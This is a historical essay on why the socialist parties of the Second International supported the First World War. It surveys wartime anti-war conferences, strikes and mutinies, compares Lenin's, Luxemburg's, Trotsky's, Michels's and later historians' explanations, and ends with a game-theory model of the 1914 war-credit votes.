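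Merrheim and Bourderon had come mainly to meet the Germans. Bourderon told them that if the two minorities supported each other, the anti-war movement would grow and might be able to end the war. The French and German delegations issued a joint declaration that condemned the violation of Belgian neutrality, demanded Belgium's independence and promised to work for peace until their governments ended the war. No other wartime episode came closer to the solidarity the International had promised, because each delegation condemned its own government alongside citizens of the enemy state, even though it then had to return home.

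The delegates were less united about what to do. Lenin and seven others wanted a call for revolution and a new International. Merrheim told Lenin that his motive was to create a new International rather than to bring peace. Several delegates wanted the manifesto to tell deputies to vote against war credits. Ledebour, who had not yet voted against them himself, threatened that the Germans would leave, and the demand was dropped. Lenin's group signed the manifesto anyway, but complained in a declaration that it gave no clear account of how to fight the war. The Bolshevik newspaper Sotsial-Demokrat printed the declaration that October (*International Socialist Conference at Zimmerwald*, 1915).

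Trotsky drafted the manifesto, and Riddell (2015) gives the full text in translation in *1915*. The delegates demanded a peace without annexations or reparations, with self-determination for nations. They accused the socialist parties of disregarding their own resolutions and said that the ISB had failed too. They argued that the leaders' conduct was largely why the workers had not yet found a way to begin "a simultaneous and effective struggle for peace in every country". But the signatories had no way to begin one either. They set up a commission in Berne under Grimm, and most of them expected it to do little more than exchange letters and publish a bulletin.

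A second conference met at Kienthal, in the Bernese Alps, from 24 to 30 April 1916. Degen counts 41 participants, while Riddell (2016), in *The Kiental Manifesto*, counts 43. More than a dozen others could not get travel documents. This time the delegates called on socialist deputies to refuse all support for the war and to vote against war credits. Ledebour's objection no longer applied, because he and nineteen colleagues had voted against credits the previous December. The delegates condemned the leaders who supported the war but did not agree on whether to revive the old International or found a new one. Degen regards Kienthal as the high point of the movement.

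Neither conference represented many workers. The organisers had chosen delegates largely through personal contacts, and censors kept the manifestos out of most newspapers. The movement was important because it spread information. After September 1915, a French socialist could learn from a leaflet that some Germans also rejected the war, which he had no way of knowing in August 1914.

### Hunger and revolt, 1916 and 1917

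German workers showed little readiness for larger peace protests before the summer of 1916, according to *Spartakusgruppe, revolutionäre Obleute und die politischen Massenstreiks in Deutschland*, a study of the Spartacus group, the shop stewards and the strikes. That changed with the arrest of Liebknecht, who had shouted "Down with the war! Down with the government!" at a demonstration in Berlin on 1 May. On 28 June, the day a military court sentenced him, about 55,000 metalworkers stopped work. Haase said the strike surprised almost everyone. Shop stewards in the Berlin engineering works had organised it without any involvement from the SPD or the union leadership.

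The strikes that followed had more to do with food. The potato harvest failed in 1916, and Germans lived on turnips through the winter. Weinhauer describes how women waiting outside shops passed on news and planned protests, which became linked with the factory strikes in 1917. That April, workers in Berlin and Leipzig struck after the authorities cut the bread ration. Ziemann (2023), in *Massenbewegungen der Arbeiterschaft im Ersten Weltkrieg*, calls this the first peak of the German mass movement. The Leipzig strikers also made political demands, including a government declaration in favour of peace without annexations.

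Hunger also helps explain why unrest shook some states more than others. Death rates among German civilians rose from 1916, whereas in France they stayed roughly level and among the poorest in Britain they probably fell. French and British workers also struck in large numbers in 1917, mostly over prices and pay. But 1914-1918-Online reports evidence that they tended to avoid striking when the news from the front was bad. Despite their grievances against employers and governments, they did not want Germany to win.

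The French mutineers of 1917 revolted against how their own commanders were fighting, and they made no attempt to coordinate with German soldiers. In April General Nivelle promised a breakthrough on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, and failed with very heavy losses. From late April into June, units in roughly half the army's divisions refused to go up to the line or to attack. Estimates of the number of men directly involved range from about 25,000 to 40,000 or more. They demanded leave, better food and an end to pointless offensives, and many also demanded peace. Some sang the *Internationale* and talked of marching on Paris. Hardly any went over to the Germans, and most soldiers already in the trenches went on holding them. Courts martial passed about 550 death sentences, and the army carried out fewer than a tenth of them. Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle, gave the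 men more leave and stopped the large attacks.

In Petrograd, where the state's authority was weakest, the same kind of revolt brought down the government. On 8 March 1917 women textile workers struck over bread, a general strike followed, and within days the garrison joined the crowds and the Tsar abdicated. The demonstrators were mostly concerned with food, the monarchy and the hardship the war caused them. Solidarity with foreign workers came afterwards. On 27 March the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates, appealed to the peoples of the world to take the question of war and peace into their own hands. It asked German workers to throw off their rulers as Russians had done. Until they did, the Soviet said, Russia would defend its revolution against conquest, which meant the Soviet still supported national defence.

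Winter (2024), in *The Great War Triggers an International Strike Wave*, treats 1917 as the dividing line of the war. Before then, he argues, governments masked the conflicts between classes and ethnic groups by forcing them together behind the war effort. The evidence on the mood of 1914 partly supports him, because workers had accepted the war without much enthusiasm. But in most places the anger that surfaced was about bread, rents and leave, rather than the hidden internationalism that "masked" suggests.

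### Stockholm

The Russian revolution made one serious attempt at international action possible. In the spring of 1917 Dutch and Scandinavian socialists invited all the International's parties to a peace conference in Stockholm, and the Petrograd Soviet issued its own call for one. For the first time since July 1914, majorities in parties on both sides were willing to meet. The SPD and the USPD sent delegations. The SFIO voted at the end of May to attend, and a British Labour conference agreed on 10 August by 1,846,000 votes to 550,000.

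The Allied governments refused to let their socialists travel to the conference. Henderson, who had argued for attending, left the war cabinet the day after the Labour vote. He had been to Russia and hoped, among other things, that the conference would strengthen a Russian government that was still fighting Germany, so internationalism was not his only motive. Some workers also opposed the meeting. In June, members of the seamen's union, who were losing comrades to German submarines every week, had refused to sail with Ramsay MacDonald when he tried to leave for Russia.

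The full conference never took place. The Zimmerwald movement held its third meeting in Stockholm in September instead, again without delegates from the Allied countries. It adopted a call for a mass strike to end the war. Poor communications kept its affiliated parties from approving the text in time, and it appeared only after the October Revolution, when, Degen says, nobody paid attention to it. The governments had withheld passports, evidently because they thought contact between socialists could harm them, so they never found out whether it would.

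### January 1918

The Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd on 7 November 1917. The next day they proposed an immediate peace without annexations or indemnities, and appealed especially to the workers of Britain, France and Germany. Negotiations with Germany opened at Brest-Litovsk in December and considerably affected workers in the Central Powers. In mid-January 1918 several hundred thousand people went on strike in Austria-Hungary, after a cut in the flour ration and amid fears that the German generals' demands would wreck the talks.

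Berlin followed on 28 January. German History in Documents and Images' *The Strikes of January 1918* puts the number of strikers there at about 400,000 and describes how the movement spread from Kiel and Hamburg to Mannheim and Augsburg. Weinhauer counts one million across Germany. The strikers' delegates demanded peace on the terms the Russians had proposed at Brest-Litovsk, and a place in the negotiations for workers' representatives from all countries. They also wanted more food, an end to military rule at home, the release of political prisoners and equal suffrage in Prussia. Ebert and Scheidemann joined the strike committee, chiefly to keep the movement under control. The army arrested the leaders and sent many strikers to the front, and the strike ended within about a week.

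This strike had a stronger element of cross-border solidarity than any other mass protest of the war, because the strikers opposed terms that their government was imposing on a defeated neighbour. Most of their demands were still about Germany, though some strikers linked the two by arguing that immediate peace was the best way to get food. The strike did not lead to a strike on the other side of the war. No large French strike for peace came until May, when workers in the Loire called for peace and revolution, and few people elsewhere in France supported them. By then the German army had been attacking in the west for two months.

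Russia's workers and soldiers stopped fighting first, and in March 1918 the German government forced Russia to give up Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine. At Zurich in 1893, Plekhanov had warned of such an outcome with the roles of Russia and Germany reversed. When the treaty came before the Reichstag, the USPD voted against it and the SPD abstained.

*Grenzen eigenständiger Organisierung* (Schmidt, 2020) compares Petrograd in 1917 with Berlin in 1918 and suggests why Russian workers went further. Russian employers and officials had blocked ordinary unions, so workers built their own organisations in the factories and became more radical as they did so. German workers had strong legal organisations, but these had committed themselves to the political truce. Germany's revolution began at the end of October 1918, when the war was already lost and sailors refused to sail out for a last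 battle against the Royal Navy. Within two weeks the Kaiser had gone and Ebert headed the government.

### Rival Internationals

The war had divided socialists, and when it ended they faced a harder question, whether to follow the Bolsheviks. Leaders of the old parties met in Berne in February 1919 to revive the Second International, and spent much of the meeting discussing who was to blame for the war. The Belgians refused to attend because the Germans would be there. In March, Lenin's supporters founded the Third or Communist International (Comintern) in Moscow. Lenin, Zinoviev, Trotsky, Platten and Rakovsky declared the Zimmerwald movement dissolved and claimed its papers for the Comintern. But most people who had been at Zimmerwald had wanted peace and had twice declined to found a new International.

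The Comintern's founders were determined not to repeat the ISB's weakness. In 1920 they set 21 conditions for membership, which required parties to expel reformists and to obey the decisions of the Comintern's congresses and executive. The conditions split the parties in which opposition to the war had been strongest. The USPD's delegates voted 236 to 156 to accept them at Halle in October, and a large majority of the SFIO did the same at Tours in December. Both minorities walked out. Merrheim, who had crossed the frontier in 1915 to meet Germans, stayed with the reformist unions.

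Parties that rejected both Moscow and the defencist leaders formed a third grouping in Vienna in February 1921, which Communists mocked as the Two-and-a-Half International. Its secretary was Friedrich Adler, whom the Austrian government had released from prison at the end of the war. Representatives of all three internationals met in Berlin in April 1922 to discuss joint action and soon fell out. What remained of the USPD rejoined the SPD that autumn.

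In May 1923 the Vienna grouping and the revived Second International merged at Hamburg as the Labour and Socialist International, again with Adler as a secretary. The delegates wrote into its constitution that the International was as necessary in war as in peace, and that member parties would treat it as the highest authority in conflicts between nations. They were answering Kautsky's verdict that the old International was no use in wartime, but they gave the new one no means of enforcing the rule.

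## Explanations of the collapse since 1914

The first people to explain the collapse were socialists who were still fighting over who should lead the movement. Haupt remarks that their quarrel produced enough books, pamphlets and articles to fill a library, and that many historians have continued to see August 1914 as the participants did. But the wartime writers had the advantage of personally knowing many of the people whose conduct they were explaining.

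### Lenin and the better-paid workers

In his 1915 pamphlet *The Collapse of the Second International*, Lenin accused the leaders of treachery and used the Basel manifesto as his proof. He pointed out that the manifesto had described this war, including the quarrels between Austria and Serbia and between Britain and Germany, and had rejected every pretext that it could serve the people. The socialists who now defended the war avoided mentioning the manifesto or, like Kautsky, quoted it without the revolutionary passages. Some of them said that the movement needed to analyse imperialism further before it could agree on tactics. Lenin answered that socialist parties were fighting organisations and "not debating clubs".

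Lenin blamed the treachery on what he called opportunism, which meant sacrificing the lasting interests of most workers to the short-term interests of a few. He had little interest in the biographies of individual traitors. In the richer countries, he argued, employers had passed on a small part of the profits of empire to a thin upper layer of workers. Deputies, journalists and union officials had come to share that layer's comforts and its habit of staying within the law. These people gained when their own country did well against its rivals. In his view, they had cooperated with employers and governments for years, and in August 1914 they did so openly. In October 1916 he still called the connection between imperialism and the victory of opportunism the fundamental question of socialism.

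A thin layer could hardly have swayed a party of a million members by itself, so Lenin added that the state had helped it. He wrote that Südekum had proved stronger than a hundred Haases because the government and the General Staff backed him. Newspapers spread Südekum's views in millions of copies, while the censor silenced his opponents. Those opponents could have reached the workers only by illegal means, and after twenty-five years of using their legal rights, the parties did not know how to do that.

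As evidence, Lenin compared the old division between reformists and revolutionaries in ten countries with the new one between supporters and opponents of the war. He found that the two largely matched in eight countries (Germany, Britain, Russia, Italy, Holland, Sweden, Bulgaria and Switzerland) but not in France and Belgium.

Lenin's count is less impressive than it looks. Holland, Sweden, Bulgaria and Switzerland were neutral when he made it, so their socialists could condemn or excuse the German party with few consequences for themselves. Germany had invaded both exceptions, which suggests that invasion mattered more there than the old factions. The British result depends on how Lenin sorted the parties. He compared the British Socialist Party, a Marxist group that had rejected an internationalist resolution by 84 votes to 66, with a reformist "bloc" of the Labour Party, the Fabians and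 the Independent Labour Party. He estimated that less than a seventh of this bloc was internationalist. But the Independent Labour Party had opposed the war from the start, and most of its members were reformists. By counting it with a much larger body that supported the war, Lenin largely hid the British case that least fit his argument.

The economic half of the argument also has trouble explaining the strikes. Skilled engineering workers, who were among the best paid in Germany, organised the Berlin strike for Liebknecht in June 1916, and Merrheim led the equivalent union in France. If the profits of empire had bought off any workers, they should have bought off these. Lenin replied to such objections that social science deals with mass phenomena and that a few people changing sides proves nothing. His reply is fair when the example is an individual politician, but it doesn't account for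 55,000 strikers.

Lenin's theory fits Russia better. He thought that a few Russian intellectuals and workers had also shared in the privileges of a great power and had therefore supported the war, while the party's whole history had prepared its other members for internationalism. But the Menshevik deputies, whom he regarded as the reformist wing, walked out of the Duma with the Bolsheviks.

### Kautsky and Luxemburg

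Kautsky denied that the International had collapsed. In the first months of the war, he argued in *Die Neue Zeit*, the theoretical journal he edited, that it was essentially a peacetime instrument. In wartime, socialists everywhere had the same right and duty to defend their own country, so none could reproach the others. He wrote that the French and the Germans differed because of where they lived, not over principle, so the difference would end with the war. *Die Spaltung in der deutschen Sozialdemokratie*, a German wartime article, quotes a writer who appears to be Kautsky on the "fatal dilemma" between defending one's home and international solidarity. The writer advised critics to keep quiet for the time being because a party needed discipline in wartime as much as an army did.

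Kautsky described the International's wartime condition accurately, but he did not explain why so many socialists had come to see the war as their own nation's business. He had given a better account at the SPD's Essen congress of 1907, where he argued against Bebel that socialists could not rely on telling a defensive war from an aggressive one. Different governments were the aggressor at different times, and each could deceive its people. The German and French governments might each convince their workers that they were under attack, and the workers would then kill each other with equal enthusiasm. He wanted socialists to judge a war by the interests of workers everywhere instead. In August 1914 events went much as he had feared, yet he advised the SPD caucus to approve the war credits if the government gave guarantees.

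Luxemburg (1915), in *Rebuilding the International*, mocked Kautsky's theory by rewriting the appeal of the Communist Manifesto to fit it, so that workers of all countries should now "unite in peace-time and cut each other's throats in war". She mainly objected that the causes of class conflict do not go away when a war starts. Employers were making larger profits out of their workers than before, and the government had suspended constitutional rights. Workers therefore had more reason to resist, and Kautsky had not explained why they should stop.

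The SPD also remained active during the war, when a mere instrument of peace should have become inactive. Luxemburg listed what the movement had done for the war since 4 August: the unions had suspended their wage claims, socialist women had turned from agitation to helping soldiers' families, and most of the party's newspapers presented the war as the workers' own cause. Party leaders also discouraged members from expressing doubts.

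This led her to her own explanation, that a handful of deputies had been able to reverse the course of a body of four million people because it was so well organised and disciplined. For fifty years the party had trained workers to act together under central direction, and in August the centre directed them to support the war. She thought French socialists were less useful to their government because they had less of this training.

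Luxemburg (1916) developed the case at greater length in *The Junius Pamphlet*, which she wrote in prison between February and April 1915 and published in Zurich a year later under the name Junius. She claimed that the deputies' vote prompted union leaders to settle every labour dispute at once, but the General Commission had called off strikes on 2 August, the day before the caucus met. Luxemburg may still have been right about discipline, since union members obeyed their leaders just as party members did, but by putting the vote first, she gives the deputies too much of the responsibility.

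According to Haupt, she also came to believe that socialists had overestimated how far internationalist ideas had reached ordinary workers, and that she herself had neglected the strength of nationalism. This is hard to reconcile with her argument about discipline. Different leaders could have kept workers out of the war if workers supported it out of obedience, but would have made little difference if workers had never been internationalists. Events in Britain point to the second possibility, because Hardie and MacDonald publicly opposed the war from the beginning and few workers followed them.

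Defencists most often told Luxemburg that when a house is on fire, people should put out the blaze before they look for whoever lit it. She replied that none of the great powers was fighting for its national freedom, and that a people defended itself best by making a revolution, as the French had in 1793. This was a serious answer to German socialists, but it offered little to Belgian socialists, who had only days to act before the German army arrived.

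### Trotsky and the force of mobilisation

Trotsky (1914) was less interested in blame. In *The War and the International*, he first asked whether socialists could have obstructed the call-up, and concluded that they could not. When a state mobilises, he argued, it concentrates all its power and has every other party on its side. It also brings into public life millions of people whom socialists had never reached, such as craftsmen, small farmers and farm labourers. In uniform, each of them counts for as much as an experienced trade unionist. They begin to care about their country's fate and hope that something in their lives will change. In a revolution they attach those hopes to the workers' movement, but in a war they attach them to the government and the army. Many workers feel the same, so committed socialists are in a minority just as the call-up is breaking up their organisations.

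He thought this would happen whether or not the war was popular. The war against Japan was unpopular in Russia, yet for its first six months it nearly smothered the revolutionary movement. Bebel had therefore been right to refuse the pledge the French wanted.

Mobilisation did not require anyone to vote for war credits. Trotsky believed that the parties would have done their duty by condemning the war, refusing the credits, declining all responsibility and waiting. He expected that they would have lost influence at first but won back several times as much once the mood changed. Haupt later drew much the same distinction, between failure and collapse. Mobilisation explained only the failure, since the deputies in Serbia and Russia also faced mobilised states but refused to vote for the credits.

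Trotsky accepted this and asked what the older parties had in common that the Serbian and Russian ones lacked. He decided it was the forty-five years since the Franco-Prussian War, in which they had found no opening for revolution and many for small improvements. The SPD kept its revolutionary theory but put its energy into winning seats and building ninety-one daily newspapers and sixty-five printing works. The unions bargained in export industries, so their members' wages depended partly on how well the state defended foreign markets. Trotsky said socialists had never discussed this dependence, and he only sketched it briefly himself. But he had seen its political side when he asked a respected SPD official what Russian socialists should tell Russian workers about German bullets that had the party's approval. The official answered, "We cannot make our policy for Russia, we make it for Germany."

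### The stake in the nation

Historians after 1945 took up this second half of Trotsky's argument but mostly left out his revolutionary conclusions. Haupt credits them with showing how the SPD became part of the society and politics of the German Empire while its language remained Marxist. On this view, workers gradually acquired things they could lose if the state lost a war. German men could vote for the Reichstag from 1871. In the 1880s Bismarck introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age. State schools taught workers' children to think of themselves as Germans.

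In *Reform and Revolution*, Mattick reaches a similar conclusion by looking at wages. Employers can afford to raise wages when their business is growing, and where nations compete for markets, one nation's business grows partly by taking markets from another's. A union that bargains at home therefore "cannot help favoring the expansion of the national capital", whatever its members think about the workers of other countries. He adds that workers could get some of the dignity that society denied them as workers by being citizens of the nation.

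Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Bethmann-Hollweg who wrote under the name Ruedorffer, predicted the collapse in a book dated October 1913. He said that governments had nothing to fear from the Social Democrats' international manifestos because the party was becoming more and more national. Lenin quoted the passage with bitter approval. Riezler's prediction is better evidence than most of what people wrote after August 1914, because he could not have known the outcome and his employer had good reason to want an accurate forecast.

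However, the parties whose members had the most to lose did not always support the war. The Hungarian party supported it even though most Hungarian workers could not vote. The Italian party refused to, although Italy had given nearly all its adult men the vote in 1912. Even in Germany, workers had some influence in the Reichstag but very little in the Prussian parliament, and the authorities treated them as unreliable subjects.

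Smaldone suggests that German socialists wanted to prove their worth as citizens despite their second-class status. Other historians speak of "negative integration", meaning that workers stayed outside the nation's institutions but felt at home in a large movement that had accommodated itself to the state. Both ideas are plausible for the SPD, but they make the integration thesis very hard to refute, because it can explain support for the war whether workers had rights to defend or lacked rights and hoped to earn them.

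The thesis also does little to explain the timing. The Germans who went on strike in 1917 and 1918 had the same schooling and insurance as in 1914. A stake in the nation may explain why many workers were ready to believe their government when the war began, but something else must explain why they later stopped believing it.

### Michels and the officials

Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had once belonged to the SPD, published his explanation three years before the collapse. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that a large party needs full-time officials, who soon know far more about its business than the members do. The party gives them a salary and standing they could not easily find elsewhere, and they could lose both if the state dissolved it. They therefore gradually come to treat the party's survival as the purpose of their work and avoid serious conflict with the government.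 Michels added a chapter on the war to the 1915 English edition, presenting the events of August 1914 as confirmation of his argument.

Several leaders said much the same about themselves. The first argument Trotsky heard from a leading German socialist was that any other course would have ruined the party's organisation and presses. Adler had feared in Brussels that thirty years' work could be lost. Smaldone notes that most of the younger SPD leaders had made their careers inside the movement, as administrators, journalists, organisers and deputies, and many had grown comfortable there. The government's promise to leave the party's newspapers and organisation alone appealed to this concern.

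But fear for their organisations would give socialist leaders a reason to keep quiet, and the parties did much more than that. Austrian socialists had no vote to cast, yet their newspaper celebrated the German socialists' vote for war credits. By Trotsky's count, none of the SPD's ninety-one dailies protested against the invasion of Belgium. A defender of Michels could answer that under military censorship a paper had to keep earning the government's tolerance. *Vorwärts*, for example, was allowed to continue only after agreeing not to discuss class conflict. This answer is reasonable for Germany, but the British government was not threatening to dissolve the Labour Party, and most Labour members supported the war too.

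Michels's argument about loyalty to the organisation fits the German caucus, but it explains the opponents of the war credits better than the supporters. The right-wing deputies who had been ready to break discipline, about thirty by Ströbel's estimate, were prepared to risk splitting the party, while the opponents gave way and kept it together. Such loyalty better explains why Haase read out the party's declaration on 4 August than why David voted for the credits.

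### Kriegel, Haupt and Mulholland

In the 1960s Annie Kriegel, a historian of French communism, explained the collapse mainly as a conflict of loyalties. In peacetime, she argued, a French worker could be loyal to both his class and his nation without having to rank them. The war forced him to choose, and he chose the nation. On this account, the reversal was so sudden because the two loyalties had not clashed before.

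Haupt points out that socialist leaders on both sides had already used this argument to excuse themselves. They said they had suddenly faced a situation with no way out and had to choose between the International and the nation. The Germans then blamed Russia, and the French and Belgians blamed Germany. In 1915 Christian Rakovsky, a leading socialist in Romania, said that socialists everywhere had thought it their duty before the war to blame their own government first, but that each party was now blaming the governments on the other side.

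The leaders had more options than they claimed. A deputy could abstain, as Molkenbuhr at first meant to do, or attach conditions, as Kautsky proposed. The Italians later found a formula for neither supporting nor sabotaging a war, and the joint declaration that French and German delegates made at Zimmerwald was compatible with loyalty to both class and nation. A conscript, however, could only report for duty or face a court martial. Kriegel's account is therefore more convincing about the millions who received call-up papers than about the few hundred deputies who voted.

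Haupt rejects the two most popular accounts, that the leaders betrayed their principles and that national feeling overwhelmed the movement. He objects that the first relies on hindsight. Historians who knew what happened on 4 August, he complains, blamed the leaders for failing to foresee it in July, or collected scraps of evidence to show that the leaders had planned it. He also thinks that Lenin judged the leaders by an outdated standard, because they had been moving away from the Basel manifesto's analysis since 1913.

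This is a good defence against the charge of duplicity, but it does not fully answer Lenin. Although the leaders had grown more hopeful about peace, they had not withdrawn the resolutions against voting money for armies, and nobody had proposed doing so.

The peace demonstrations of late July and the resignation that Becker, Verhey and Kruse found at mobilisation support Haupt's second objection. Scheidemann, who had no reason to flatter the party's critics, also recalled in his memoirs that the great majority of people had been against war. In Haupt's view, the war brought out a resignation that had long been growing in the International. His evidence comes mainly from the International Socialist Bureau's papers, which show clearly why the leaders had no plan but reveal less about why deputies without a plan voted yes.

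Historians then largely lost interest in the question. Mulholland explains, following Jay Winter, that from the 1960s they turned from the politics of the labour movement to the social history of workers, and that from the 1980s many stopped studying workers too. In his 2015 article, he argues that the parties reversed their position much less than people had assumed, since they were trying to apply their old doctrine of national defence to a war it no longer fitted. Some socialists concluded that workers in every country had some right to fight for their country. Lenin drew the opposite conclusion, that all the capitalist countries were guilty.

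Mulholland has good evidence that the doctrine was sincerely held. The SPD majority kept insisting that it supported only a defensive war, and in July 1917 it co-sponsored a peace resolution in the Reichstag. He concedes that the majority was ambiguous, at best, about moving frontiers for post-war security, and that Allied socialists were no clearer.

The strongest evidence against him is Serbia, where the socialists voted against war credits even though the doctrine most plainly justified voting for them. Germany also counts against him, because the doctrine did not tell socialists to give up all opposition at home or to keep quiet about Belgium. According to Smaldone, Josef Bloch, the leading journalist of the SPD's right wing, accepted the attack on Belgium and did not change his views when it became clear that the government wanted annexations. People like Bloch were not applying a doctrine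 of defence, though Haase, Kautsky and Bernstein probably were when they turned against the war in 1915 over the same annexations.

### Left and right, 1912 and 1914

These accounts can be tested against two facts. One is that a socialist's stand on the war did not reliably follow from his place on the party's left or right. Mulholland cites the historian S. F. Kissin, who reached this conclusion about the movement in general in his study of Marxists and war. In a speech at Marx's grave in London, Vandervelde named several prominent Marxists who supported the Allies, including Guesde, Hyndman, Plekhanov and Hendrik de Man. Bernstein, whom the German left had attacked for years, joined the opposition in 1915. Paul Lensch, who had spoken against the war credits in the caucus, became one of the war's most enthusiastic defenders.

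A socialist's faction made support for the war more or less likely but did not determine it. Most of the fourteen opponents in the SPD caucus came from the left, and Italy's pro-war socialists came largely from the reformist right. Many people at the time were therefore partly right to see the SPD's split, as the article on it describes, as a new round in the old quarrel between Marxists and revisionists. But the socialists who broke with their faction's usual stand are a serious problem for Lenin, who treated opportunism and support for the war as a single tendency. Michels can explain them, because he expected revolutionary and reformist officials to behave alike. Mulholland can too, because both wings accepted national defence.

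In 1912 the same leaders had done what they promised. When war broke out in the Balkans, they organised protests across Europe that, according to Smaldone, drew hundreds of thousands of people. Jaurès assured a friend that four million German socialists would rise and execute the Kaiser if he tried to start a war. If comfort, salaries and a share in the profits of empire had already corrupted the leaders, it is unclear why they organised these protests. Workers' stake in the nation was also about the same in 1912 and 1914, so it cannot by itself explain why socialists responded differently.

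The most likely reason for the difference is that keeping the promise was much less risky in 1912. No great power mobilised against another, no government asked for a war loan, and no invading army was near. A party could demonstrate without endangering its newspapers, and probably gained members by doing so. The leaders' record in 1912 therefore shows that they were willing to protest, but not that they were willing to defy their government in a war. It also supports explanations that include something new in 1914, such as Trotsky's mobilised state, Kriegel's forced choice or the belief that one's own country was under attack.

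Most of these explanations are compatible. A worker's stake in the nation could have made him inclined to trust his government, while the interests of party officials discouraged them from preparing for a confrontation. Mobilisation then removed the chance of stopping the war, and the doctrine of defence gave socialists a reason for supporting it that they could respect. Lenin and Mulholland, however, cannot both be right about whether the leaders abandoned their convictions or acted on them. To separate the explanations, historians would need comparisons within parties as well as between countries:

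| Explanation | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid workers gained from empire (Lenin) | Whether the best-paid trades supported the war longest | Against: skilled metalworkers led anti-war strikes in Berlin |
| Discipline turned workers round (Luxemburg) | Whether workers refused where their leaders did | Against, in Britain. Conscription hides the answer in Serbia and Russia |
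| Workers had a stake in the nation | Whether support was weaker where workers had fewer rights | Mixed: Hungary against, Russia and Serbia for |
| Officials protected the organisation (Michels) | Whether salaried officials supported the war more than deputies with other incomes | Unclear: loyalty to the party also led opponents of the credits to vote for them |
| Socialists applied the doctrine of defence (Mulholland) | Whether supporters turned against the war when its aims changed | Divided: Haase and Bernstein did, David and Scheidemann did not |

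The last test is the most informative because it compares members of the same party, who faced the same government and had much the same information. By the summer of 1915 they all knew that powerful interests in Germany wanted annexations. Those who then moved into opposition had probably meant what they said about defence in August 1914. Those who kept supporting the war either still thought the danger from Russia outweighed everything else or had never supported it for defence alone.

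## The vote as a coordination problem

Most of these explanations attribute each party's vote for the credits to something within the party, such as its officials, its doctrine or its members' stake in the nation. Francisco Herreros's *The Dilemma of Social Democracy in 1914* (2003) asks whether two parties that both wanted to refuse the credits could still have voted for them. His *Confianza y cooperación*, written in Spanish under the name Herreros Vázquez, gives the full mathematics of the argument. He objects that historians have usually inferred what the leaders wanted from how they voted, which is unsafe because people who want different things may cast the same vote.

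### Two parties and two votes

Herreros uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In his model, the SPD and the SFIO vote at the same moment, as they nearly did on 4 August. Each party is either internationalist or chauvinist, and it knows its own type but can only guess the other's. A chauvinist party votes Yes whatever it expects the other to do. An internationalist party most wants both to vote No.

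An internationalist party's vote depends on four quantities. A joint refusal has value *a* to the party, and any other outcome has a lower value *b*. Voting No subtracts *c* for the punishment the party expects from its government, and voting Yes subtracts *r* for breaking its own principles. The table shows the value of each choice, with an example in which *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and *r* = 1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

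| An internationalist party votes | If the other party votes No | If the other party votes Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | a − c = 5 | b − c = −3 |
| Yes | b − r = 1 | b − r = 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other party votes No. Voting No is then worth p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − c) on average, which simplifies to b − c + p(a − b). Voting Yes is worth b − r. Voting No is therefore at least as good as voting Yes when

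p ≥ (c − r)/(a − b).

The numerator is how much worse it is for a party to defy the government than to break its principles. The denominator is how much better refusing is when the other side also refuses. In the example the threshold is 4/8, or 50 per cent. A party that thought the other side had a 40 per cent chance of voting No would expect 0.2 from voting No and 1 from voting Yes, so it would vote Yes, even though a joint refusal would have been worth 5.

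This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers joint action but will act only if it is confident enough that the other will. Enough trust therefore solves the problem, unlike in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating even when it is sure the other will cooperate.

Conviction can make up for a lack of trust. If *r* rises from 1 to 3, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and once *r* is at least as large as *c*, the party votes No whatever it expects. The Serbian deputies, who refused without waiting to hear from anyone, would have to be such a party. Herreros accepts that his result also fits the older view that the German and French parties were not internationalist enough. A Yes vote shows only that a party had less trust than its convictions required, so either weak trust or weak conviction could explain it.

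His threshold is for each party's confidence that the other is internationalist, and his proof assumes that an internationalist partner votes No. But an internationalist partner might lose its nerve. Suppose the French were 80 per cent sure that the SPD was internationalist, but thought an internationalist SPD only 60 per cent likely to risk a No. They would then put the chance of a German No at 48 per cent, just below the threshold. Even two parties that were certain of each other's principles could both vote Yes if each expected the other to.

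### More than two parties

The International had many more than two members. Suppose the SPD would get the full value of a joint refusal only if the French, Belgian, British and Russian parties all refused too, and that the four decided independently. The chance that all four refuse still has to reach 50 per cent, so each must be about 84 per cent likely to refuse (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Even if the SPD had considerable trust in the others and thought each 70 per cent likely to refuse, the chance of all four doing so would be only 24 per cent. With nine other parties, each would have to be about 93 per cent likely to refuse.

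This example sets a high bar because it assumes that all four parties had to refuse and that each decided independently. If three refusals were enough, each party would need to be only about 61 per cent likely to refuse. Nor were the decisions independent. The parties read the same resolutions and watched each other, so one refusal would have made others more likely. In the extreme case where all four moved together, the threshold would again be 50 per cent. But this dependence could also make refusal less likely. News that one party had voted for the credits would lower everyone's estimate of the chance that the others would refuse, and the largest party in the International was among the first to vote.

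### Voting first, or sending an envoy

Herreros considers whether voting in turn would have solved the problem. If the SFIO goes first and votes No, the SPD knows the SFIO is internationalist. An internationalist SPD will then also vote No, because a joint refusal is worth 5 to it and a Yes only 1. But the SFIO still has to vote without knowing whether the SPD is internationalist, and it needs the same 50 per cent confidence as before. Herreros concludes that voting in turn might have changed nothing.

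He is too pessimistic here. The party that votes first no longer has to worry that its partner will lose its nerve, since the partner will see the No before it decides. In the example where the French were 80 per cent sure of the SPD's principles but only 60 per cent sure of its courage, they would have voted Yes in a simultaneous vote. Voting first, they would expect 3.4 from a No and 1 from a Yes. A day between the two votes could therefore have helped, but only if the parties trusted each other's principles.

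In Herreros's last variant, the SPD can send an envoy to Paris before the vote. He adds a benefit *d* for sending one, because the party could later say that it had tried everything to prevent the war. An internationalist SPD and a chauvinist one would both gain *d*, so both send an envoy, and the French learn nothing from his arrival. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. If only an internationalist SPD sent envoys, the French would believe any envoy who came. But a chauvinist SPD would then send one too, to gain *d*, and the French would again learn nothing from his arrival.

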